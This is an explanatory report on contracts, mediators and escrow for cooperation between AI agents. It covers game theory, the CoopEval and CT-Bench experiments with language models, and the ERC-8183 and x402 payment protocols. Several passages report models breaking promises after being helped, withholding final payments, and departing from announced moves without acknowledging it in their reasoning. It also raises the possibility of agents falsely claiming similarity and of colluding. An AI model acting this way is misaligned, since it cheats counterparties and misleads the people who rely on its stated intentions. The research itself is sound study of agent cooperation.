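But A can do better by changing its own promise. Suppose A offers B 1.1 for every contribution that either player makes, while B's promise of 2 still stands. A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B can see this but still contributes, because that gives it 0.1 instead of 0. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. B could have done the same to A, so the two fair promises are not stable.

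Jackson and Wilkie test whether an outcome can be stable by comparing it with each player's solo payoff, which is what that player could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players who do not randomise over their promises, an outcome can be stable only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. In the contribution game the solo payoff is 3, and no outcome gives both players 3.

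Tewolde and colleagues' summary of this result, that one-sided promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is too broad. In the file exchange, the best A can do alone is to pay B slightly more than 1 for cooperating and then defect. This gets A as close to 2 as it likes, so its solo payoff equals its payoff from mutual cooperation, and the test does not rule cooperation out, though only barely. If defecting against a cooperator paid 3.5 instead of 3, A could secure almost 2.5 and cooperation would fail the test. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) likewise cite earlier work in which the efficient outcome is out of reach only for certain Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players who do not know the exact payoffs have little reason to rely on one-sided promises.

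A promise to pay someone can work as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, each gets −10, and if both swerve, each gets 0. If only B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. If only A swerves, A gets 1 and B gets 2, which is the best total. Suppose A promises to pay B 20 in that last case. Swerving while B goes straight would then leave A with −19, which is worse than the −10 from crashing, so A goes straight whatever B does, and B does best to swerve. A gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20.

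Geffner and colleagues prove that a vote can solve this problem. After the players have made their promises, each can vote to cancel all of them, and a single vote returns everyone to the original game. The players can then reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. But this lets a player cancel someone else's binding contract, which Geffner and colleagues consider unrealistic in most settings.

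Their alternative is for players to build up their promises in rounds, with a cap on how much each can add per round. A new round starts only if everyone agrees. Suppose two players can each join a project or stay out. If both join, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. If only one joins, each gets −2, and if neither joins, each gets 0. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 one more unit if both join, so the project ends up worth 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If either departs from the plan, the rounds end and both stay out. The cap keeps any single round of promises too small to change this outcome. The method works for every finite game apart from some degenerate cases.

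Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell had already built joint acceptance into contracts for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. In their 2022 paper *Get It in Writing*, an early version of a 2024 journal article by Haupt and colleagues, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. One of their examples is the file exchange with 3 subtracted from every payoff and *t* set to 1.5. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and write any contract they need, every equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain. In the file exchange, it could add a signing fee of almost 1, leaving itself nearly 3 and the other agent slightly more than 1, so the other agent would still do better by signing.

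### Mediators

A mediator, which acts for the players who delegate to it, can secure cooperation without any payments. It publishes its plan in advance. Suppose a mediator for the file exchange sends both files if both players delegate. If only one delegates, it withholds that player's file. Delegating is now a third option:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
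| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 1 more if B delegates, so A risks nothing by delegating instead of defecting. The incentive is weaker than under the contract, because A gains only if B delegates too. The mediator has to defect for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and B could exploit A by defecting.

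A payment contract needs someone who can observe the moves and transfer money. A mediator must be able to make the moves itself, so both players have to give it their files beforehand. An operator can then no longer receive the other side's file and switch off the machine to avoid sending its own, because the mediator already has both. The players must instead trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

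### How the experiment worked

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared payment contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation, which need no outside enforcement. The players were six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-30B. Each model played every other model and copies of itself.

The models played four games:

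- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the file exchange.
- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or put into a shared pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 1.5, but a player who keeps its point while the other two contribute gets 2.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to be slightly cheaper than the other, which pushes both down to 2.
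- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give a partner more money, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The prompts left out the names of the games and called the moves A0, A1 and so on, to make it harder for the models to rely on remembered answers. Each model gave a percentage for each move, and the software drew a move at random using those percentages, because language models are bad at randomising.

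For contracts and mediators, each model first wrote a proposal, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The software picked the one with the most votes, breaking ties at random. A contract set, for each move, how much a player who made it would receive from the others or pay them. It took effect only if everyone signed. In the file exchange, a contract that awards *t* for cooperating and nothing for defecting is the same as the one above, because the payments cancel out when both players cooperate.

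In repeated play, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round. In the simple version, they could see how their new partner had recently played. In the fuller version, they could also see how that partner's earlier opponents had behaved, and how those opponents' own opponents had behaved.

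Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

### What the models achieved

Tewolde and colleagues scale the results so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The table shows the average for each arrangement. The figures for single games are their reported average payoffs converted to the same scale.

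| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

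Contracts did best overall, but almost all of their lead over mediators comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. The two did about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both did worse than repeated play in the trust game. These results give little reason to prefer a contract to a mediator when two players face a simple choice.

The models benefited very unequally from contracts. The two versions of Gemini averaged scores above 1, better than if everyone had cooperated. They could do this by collecting payments or by defecting while others cooperated. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Claude 0.56, although Claude's results varied a lot. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff under contracts was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

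Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored better, starting with equal shares of the six models and running for 1,000 steps. Without any arrangement, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games, lost share to models that defected. The average rose to 0.99 with repeated play and to 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because the partners change every round.

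Tewolde and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrangements hold up against strong models. Selfish competition favoured cooperation, which is encouraging, but the simulation reused the scores of six fixed models. It shows what happens as models that handle contracts badly disappear, but it doesn't test contracts against a new model built to exploit them.

The result for repeated play required no enforcement, so agents that expect to deal with each other again may need little of it from outside, but repetition cannot help agents that will meet only once.

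### How good the proposals were

Most models could design a workable mediator or contract for the simpler games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it stable for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model often proposed plans that failed.

In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles, while a contract sets the same payment for a given move whoever makes it. Claude's contracts made cooperation stable in that game 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

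One good proposal was often enough, because the vote could filter out the others. Tewolde and colleagues reproduce a sample ballot on which one contract charges players 6 points for cooperating and pays them 11 for defecting, when it should reward cooperation instead. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

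The players then signed the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were less consistent about delegating to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better than mediators at first but about equally well once the weaker models had dropped out.

### Why equal guarantees led to unequal results

In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can produce full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, no player would want to change its plan at any point in the game, so players would carry out their threats. The result covers contracts and mediators, as well as repeated play and the fuller reputation record if play is likely enough to continue.

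The proof for contracts works backwards from the last step:

1. Everyone plans to propose the same contract, in which each player who makes the agreed move collects a large payment from every other player.
2. Once this contract is in force, making the agreed move is the best choice whatever the others do. The payments then cancel out.
3. Each player can foresee this, so each prefers signing to going back to the original game.
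4. For the same reason, each votes only for this contract and proposes it in the first place.

The strategy for repeated play is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect in every round after that. In the file exchange, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round. With an 80% chance of another round each time, the defector can expect four more rounds, so the loss is much larger than the gain. Even if the punishment lasts only the three rounds the models could see, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

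The simpler reputation record gives a weaker guarantee because it shows whether a player's new partner defected in the last round, but not how the player it defected against had behaved before. Players therefore cannot use it to tell a partner that was punishing a cheat, and still deserves cooperation, from one that was cheating. Cooperation can still be stable with this record, but only in the weaker sense that allows threats a player might not want to carry out.

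The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements. If A expects B to refuse a contract, A's signature changes nothing, so A loses nothing by refusing too, and the same is true for B. Likewise, a player who expects the other to defect gains nothing by delegating to a mediator. Willis and colleagues make the same point about repeated play, which adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. Christoffersen and colleagues rule out inefficient equilibria by giving one agent the right to propose the contract, but that agent then keeps the whole gain.

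The measured differences probably reflect how much a model has to predict about the other players. Once everyone has signed a good contract, a model only has to compare the payoffs of its own moves, and Tewolde and colleagues found that this decision took the simplest reasoning. A model considering a mediator has to think about whether the others will delegate. In repeated play, it has to guess how its partner will respond to past moves, and under reputation it has to guess how strangers will judge its treatment of someone else.

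The results for reputation fit this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasoning, and it found uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of the decisions made under reputation, though this reasoning may not fully reveal what led to each decision. Oddly, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. The fuller record also led to less cooperation than the simple one, although its theoretical guarantee is stronger.

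In additional Prisoner's Dilemma tests, the models under the reputation mechanism tended to cooperate more when they saw fewer past rounds, possibly because language models handle long histories badly. They also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Limits of the comparison

Every game in the experiment had a few moves and payoffs, all stated exactly in the prompt. Three runs per combination are too few to compare two models in a particular game, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on averages across many games. Even in those averages, the gap between contracts and mediators is uncertain. Contracts scored 0.80, with a reported margin of 0.04, and mediators scored 0.70, with a margin of 0.08.

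Contracts also confused weaker models. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues added the Stag Hunt, where the players only have to coordinate. All the other arrangements largely solved it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, but contracts did not. Both models averaged about 3.5 out of 5 under contracts, and Qwen3-30B did no better than with no arrangement at all. Extra rules can therefore hinder cooperation when the models would cooperate for simpler reasons.

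Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could support collusion.

The experiment also had perfect enforcement, because the experimenters' software tracked every move and transferred the points immediately. No model could refuse to pay, run out of points or dispute whether it had defected. A point was worth the same to everyone, whereas Tewolde and colleagues note that an item with sentimental value may be worth much less to the person who receives it. The contracts only had to assign a number to each of a few known moves. Two agents negotiating over a used sofa or a software job have no such list, so they have to define in words what counts as a breach.

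## Contracts that copies of one model negotiate themselves

In CT-Bench, a test that Wyse and colleagues published in July 2026, two copies of one language model have to work out what they need from each other, agree on it in words and then act on the agreement over several turns. Wyse and colleagues compare a non-binding promise with three kinds of contract that bind both sides.

### The board and the promise

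CT-Bench adapts an older research game called Colored Trails. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Moving onto a square costs one chip of its colour. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores 0. The shortest routes take six moves, so if both players take one and split the cost evenly, each keeps ten chips and scores 70.

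On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish with their own chips. On another 20, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. The prompt includes instructions for each model to act as a selfish agent and cooperate only if that strictly raises its own score. It also lists a best route for each player, so that the test measures bargaining more than path-finding.

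In the main version of the game, players can only promise to pay for some of the other player's later moves, not hand chips over in advance. Suppose Red agrees to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red squares, and Blue agrees to pay for two of Red's moves onto blue squares. When Blue reaches a red square, the software prompts Red to pay or refuse.

Once Blue has supplied the chips for both of Red's moves, both players score 70 if Red keeps its promise, but Red scores 80 and Blue scores 0 if Red breaks it. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party gives something up early and depends on the other for a return later. The problem is worst on boards where both squares next to the goal have the same colour. If both are red, Blue still needs a red chip for its second-to-last move, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue.

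### One deal in three binding forms

The copies have eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moves. They can still make voluntary promises about anything the contract leaves out. The same deal, two red squares for two blue ones, works differently in each form.

In the coded tile contract, the copies agree in ordinary prose on which squares each will pay for. A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into a structured list that gives the payer, the receiver and the colour for each square. Both copies see the list and must accept it. When Blue moves onto one of the two red squares, the software automatically takes a chip from Red. If Red has no red chip left, its score immediately becomes 0.

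**Natural-language contract.** The players negotiate in the same way, but nobody writes a list. The software keeps the whole conversation, and each time a player wants to move, Qwen-3-235B reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the chip changes hands as in the coded form. Otherwise, the player itself has to pay for the move.

In the points contract, the copies agree on how many points, from 0 to 20, each will give the other on reaching the goal, and code transfers the points at the end. Red can still refuse to spend chips on Blue's moves, but if Blue fails to reach the goal, Red loses the points Blue would have given it. If they agree on 15 points each, Red saves 10 points by keeping both chips but loses 15. One copy of GPT-4.1 proposed 10 points each as a fair deal, but at that amount Red does equally well whether or not it refuses.

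The two tile contracts remove the option of breaking the promise, while the points contract only changes what breaking it is worth.

In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, called Red and Blue, Red's opening offer included a red chip for a blue square. Blue then claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route. This was false, because each player needed the other on that board, but Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer. It isn't clear whether Blue was bluffing or had misread the board. The final contract covered six squares and would have given each copy 70 points if both followed it.

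### How often copies broke their promises

Without a contract, the copies broke 32% of their promises on average. The table shows this rate for each model, followed by the two copies' joint score as a share of the 140-point maximum. The scores cover all 80 boards.

| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Coded tile contract | Natural-language contract | Points contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
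| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| All models | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Both players had identical weights in all of these games, but this did not make their promises reliable. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with two of the other models on the boards where each player needs the other. Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of 133. These rates are close to those between copies, so whether a promise was kept depended mainly on which model made it.

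The prompts refer only to "the other player", so no copy was told that it was facing a copy. This may have affected the results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was to them before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. At a score of 100%, six of the nine always cooperated. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score, and Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

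Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning by assuming that if one player changes its move, the other makes the same change with probability *b*. In the file exchange, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection then gets 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*b* on average. Mutual cooperation gives 2, so it is stable if *b* is at least one half.

However, a similarity score is a weak basis for trust between strangers. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, so an agent might win cooperation by falsely claiming to be similar. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models they were playing against themselves in a 20-round public goods game. Being told this raised or lowered the models' contributions depending on their instructions, and most of the differences shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped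 repeating the rules.

All six models in CT-Bench date from 2025, but there is little sign that newer models keep agreements more often. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out eleven-week supply contracts with no enforcement. The other party was a program that complied for as long as the model did. The models still broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. In that role it scored 366 on average, compared with 344 for a customer program that complied unless the supplier broke the contract first.

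When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, the breach rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models usually earned less. A principal who benefits from broken contracts therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports that nine frontier models departed from their announced moves in about 56.6% of scenarios, and that most of the models did so without acknowledging the broken promise in their written reasoning.

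### How much binding added

Coded tile contracts raised the average joint score from 0.77 to 0.89. Almost all of the increase came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, whose scores rose by between 0.16 and 0.30. The other three models' scores changed by 0.02 or less. Two of them, Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick, had little room to improve because they already scored above 0.9 without a contract.

How often a model breaks its promises does not fully predict how much it gains from a contract. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises, yet coded contracts did not raise its score. One possible reason is that both Llama models were unusually generous despite instructions to act selfishly. In another version of the game, they often agreed to trades that did not benefit them.

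The contracts seem to have worked by replacing promises. The copies made 38% fewer voluntary promises when they had a coded contract, but they still broke 29% of those they made. The points contract, which rewards a player for helping the other to finish, lowered the rate of broken promises only from 32% to 30%. On the boards where one player controls both squares next to the goal, it lowered that player's rate from 30% to 21%.

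A binding contract also adds less when two agents can exchange both halves of a deal at once, because there is little later behaviour for it to govern. In the other version of the game, where players swap chips on the spot, the copies averaged 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a coded one.

In games between different models, a contract protects the more reliable player. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped paying. Qwen averaged about 52 points and GPT-4.1 about 3. With coded contracts, Qwen averaged 65 and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.

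### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

On the boards where each player needs two chips from the other, both copies finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts, which the judge enforced.

Wyse and colleagues attribute the gap to what happened after signing. Under both tile contracts, the copies covered about 2.6 of the four squares they needed per game and had to arrange the rest through voluntary promises. With coded contracts, they proposed 3.0 such promises per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When a model declined to make a further arrangement, its written reasoning cited the existing contract 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contract and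 assumed that it already covered what they needed.

This is plausible, but the two forms differ in more than wording. In the coded form, the copies have to confirm a short list of the covered squares, which gives them a chance to notice what is missing, whereas in the natural-language form they have only the conversation. A plain-English summary that both copies had to approve might have closed much of the gap without any code.

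The judge's errors could also have contributed. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found three mistakes. In each, the judge confused a square with a nearby one that the agreement mentioned. This check could not find moves that the judge wrongly refused, which would leave a player stuck. The similar number of covered squares in both forms suggests that such refusals were rare.

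Most of these figures come from a single run per board, so one game changes a model's success rate on 20 boards by 5 percentage points. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board and found the same ranking of contract types, but the share of games in which both copies finished changed by 10 points with natural-language contracts and by about 3 points or less with coded contracts.

### Who gained on the unequal boards

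On the boards where only Blue needs help, no pair of copies without a contract left both players better off than if they had never interacted. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Both players were better off than if they had never interacted in only 6% of the games with these contracts.

The payoffs explain why Red found it hard to gain. If Red and Blue each pay for one of the other's moves, Red spends one chip and saves one, so it gains only if Blue's chips give it a shorter route. To exploit this, a model has to think about the contract and a new route at the same time. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often failed to do so and settled for balanced deals. In 49% of the coded contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of squares.

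Points contracts produced much more lopsided deals. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any points, and for the Qwen models this rose to 74%. Wyse and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the contract, because points allow very unequal terms. Points are also simpler to bargain over, since Red can use its stronger position to get more of them without finding a new route.

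In one game, a copy of GPT-4.1 playing Red asked for 20 points in return for its help, which Blue described as a single red chip. Blue offered 5, then 15, and they settled on 18 points for Red and none for Blue. If one chip was enough, Red gained 13 points overall, and Blue still scored more than the 0 it would have got alone. Deals like this are unequal, but they give Red a reason to help, which an even swap of chips does not.

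Some of the inequality came from the speaking order and from what the agents could see. Red always spoke first, and it secured about 60% of the points even on boards where neither player had an advantage. On the unequal boards, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 points when they could not. A principal whose agent is in the weaker position therefore has good reason to hide that weakness.

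### What the contracts left out

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) notes that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete, so they depend on outside structures such as law and custom to fill the gaps. The contracts in CT-Bench covered only about 2.6 of the four squares that mattered, so they were incomplete even though nothing on the board could change. The code enforced the listed squares exactly, but it could not distinguish squares the copies had left out on purpose from those they had left out by mistake.

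Sajja and Zimmermann added uncertainty. In their main setting, a caterer has to deliver dishes while ingredient prices change, deliveries fall short and stock spoils, none of which the customer can see. The three models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included a clause for short deliveries, such as one letting the caterer substitute another dish, make up the shortfall later or accept a lower payment. Only 77.4% of the contracts gave the parties at least a 95% chance of being able to comply. In the two most uncertain environments, only 3 of the 9 model pairings in one and 7 in the other reached deals that benefited both sides on average.

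The models included such clauses when prompted, but the clauses did little to make compliance more likely. A contract written by a capable model may therefore still fail when something unexpected happens. Wyse and colleagues likewise expect that precise coded contracts may do worse when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

Flexible wording can cover more situations, but someone then has to interpret it, and language models may be able to help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that AI could recover a missing contract term from the rest of the text with more than 90% accuracy, and argues that the same probably holds for many terms the parties never wrote. This would not apply where the parties deliberately disagreed. The paper also warns that disputes could become contests over whose model or prompt is better, and proposes using existing contract doctrine to avoid this.

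Establishing what happened may be harder than interpreting the text. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where holders of a token called UMA vote on contested outcomes. Language models with access to public information agreed closely with the final rulings. The disputes mostly arose from late or conflicting evidence, not from the text of the rules. The judge in CT-Bench never faced this difficulty because the software recorded every position and chip correctly, but a judge of escrowed work would face it routinely.

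The coded contracts also relied on a judgement, made before the game instead of during it. A model translated the conversation into a list, and each copy had to check that the list matched what it had agreed to. Mistakes are safer to find at this stage because either side can still refuse to sign.

### Enforcement that never fails

In CT-Bench, the experimenters' software holds all the chips and moves them when a contract applies, so neither copy can refuse a payment that the contract covers. The software can also set a player's score to 0 without having to find the player or collect anything. Contracts cost nothing to write, the judge charges no fee, and nobody can bribe it or contest its decisions.

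Other simulated studies of contracts, including the one by Tewolde and colleagues, share this feature. Christoffersen and colleagues write the contract's payments into each agent's reward and state that there is therefore "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". These studies show what agents can achieve if a contract is certain to hold, but not how often a real contract would hold or whether the possibility of a penalty would deter a model from breaking it.

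Suppose Blue needs two chips from Red, and enforcement works for each chip with probability 0.9. When enforcement fails, Red can choose whether to send the chip. If Red keeps 6% of its voluntary promises, as Qwen-3-30B did with its copies, each chip arrives with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.06, or about 0.91, and Blue gets both about 82% of the time. If Red keeps 99% of its promises, as Haiku 4.5 did, Blue gets both 99.8% of the time. Unreliable enforcement therefore does the most harm with the models that are least likely to keep promises voluntarily. This rough calculation treats failures as random, but a cheating agent would look for them.

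The tile contracts would carry over best to deals in which a program can hold everything being exchanged, such as two digital tokens. They are less informative about agreements to write software or deliver a report, because a program cannot take unfinished work from an agent the way CT-Bench takes a chip. The program can only withhold payment, which gives both sides a reason to mislead whoever judges the work.

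## Escrow for work between agents: the ERC-8183 standard

When one agent hires another to translate a manual, whichever pays or delivers first risks getting nothing in return. Escrow holds the money until someone decides whether the work is done.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for escrow for work between agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) is a published convention that lets separately written contracts and apps work together. This one dates from February 2026 and is still a draft, so its rules may change.

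The standard gives each job three roles. The client pays, the worker does the job, and the evaluator decides whether the worker gets the money. Each role belongs to an address, the blockchain's equivalent of an account number. A person, an AI agent or another smart contract can control an address, and the escrow contract cannot detect which.

### One 100-dollar job

Suppose a client's agent wants a manual translated for $100 within a week. It creates a job by giving the contract a description, a deadline, the evaluator's address and, if it has already chosen a worker, the worker's address. The job is now open, but no money has moved. The client can still cancel it, and either side can set the price.

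Once the price is set at $100, the client funds the job, and the contract moves $100 from the client's account to its own. The payment is in a token such as USDC, which is pegged to the dollar. The worker can check that the contract holds the money before starting work. If the worker disappears, the evaluator can reject the funded job, and the client gets its money back.

When the translation is ready, the worker submits a short reference to it, such as the file's fingerprint, and delivers the translation itself some other way. From this point, only the evaluator can approve or reject the work. If it approves, the contract pays the worker $100 less any fees. If it rejects, the client gets the full $100 back. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can send a transaction that returns the $100 to the client.

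| State | Where the $100 is | Possible next moves |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | Client or worker sets the price; client funds or cancels |
| Funded | In the contract | Worker submits; evaluator rejects; after the deadline, anyone triggers a refund |
| Submitted | In the contract | Evaluator approves or rejects; after the deadline, anyone triggers a refund |
| Completed | With the worker, less fees | None |
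| Rejected | With the client | None |
| Expired | With the client | None |

The last three states are permanent, and the contract pays all or nothing. A worker who finds a mistake after submitting cannot submit a corrected file. An evaluator who thinks the translation is worth $70 has to choose between $100 and zero.

### Paying per request with x402

Escrow would be cumbersome for the many services that agents buy from each other for far less than $100. The x402 protocol, which the crypto company Coinbase released in 2025 and named after the web's status code 402 ("Payment Required"), lets an agent pay for a single web request. According to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), the agent first requests something, and the server answers with the code and a price. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, does the work,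 and asks an outside service called a facilitator to settle the payment on the blockchain. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), the agent gets its result only after the payment has gone through.

Nobody in an x402 exchange judges the result. x402 can control only the order of payment and delivery, and either order leaves one side at risk. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the official x402 software on a private copy of Ethereum and deliberately caused failures. In two cases using the default order, the payment failed after the server had checked it, so the server worked unpaid. When the agent had to pay before the work began, the server never worked unpaid, but in two other cases the agent paid and received no service. Unless the payment named the exact request, someone could also use a payment for one item to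 obtain a different item at the same price.

The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival from Stripe and Tempo, also has the second weakness. In a test described in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the server accepted a payment and then failed to deliver. An agent that started again paid twice, while one that retried with its original proof of payment paid once.

These losses matter less when each payment is small. If the manual has 200 pages, the client could buy the translation at 50 cents a page and stop after the first bad one, losing 50 cents, with no need for an evaluator. This works for jobs that divide into parts the client can check quickly and use separately, such as data lookups. It works badly for software that is worthless until it is finished, where the client cannot tell good work from bad until it has paid for most of it.

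An agent can also use ERC-8183 together with x402. With an optional extension of ERC-8183, the agent signs its instructions and an x402-style facilitator submits them and pays the transaction fees, so the agent needs only a key and some tokens.

### What the escrow guarantees

If the evaluator is independent, the client cannot take back the $100 on its own between funding the job and the deadline. Because the money is already in escrow, the client also cannot turn out to be unable to pay. The worker cannot get the money without the evaluator's approval, even if it claims the translation is finished. If the worker vanishes, the client gets the money back but may have to wait until the deadline, because only the evaluator can end the job earlier.

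If the client is also the evaluator, which the standard allows, it can still withdraw its payment by rejecting the job at any time after funding it. It can even read the finished translation, reject it and get its $100 back. The worker has proof that the client had $100, but is otherwise in the same position as if it had sent an invoice.

An independent evaluator can approve an empty file or reject a perfect translation. Crapis and colleagues state this in the draft's security notes and add that rejection and expiry are final, with no arbitration. The crypto exchange OKX says in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that the standard defines dispute resolution, but the draft contains no procedure for it.

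An evaluator can also harm the worker by doing nothing. If the worker submits on time but the evaluator is offline until the deadline, the client can take back its money, even though it may already have the translation. The evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund. In tests of late approval by Sun, Xiong and colleagues, the worker got paid unless the refund reached the blockchain first. A client can therefore avoid paying for late approvals by requesting its refund promptly. An implementer who posts as mrocker in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread suggested that wallets refuse to fund any job with less than a day to run.

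A client can also leave the worker unpaid by using a hook, a second program attached to the job that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Clients might use one to check a worker's credentials before funding the job. But a hook can also block the evaluator's approval, and the client can then reclaim the money after the deadline through a refund that no hook can block. In the published code, the client can choose only hooks that an administrator has approved, but the worker still needs to read the hook before accepting the job.

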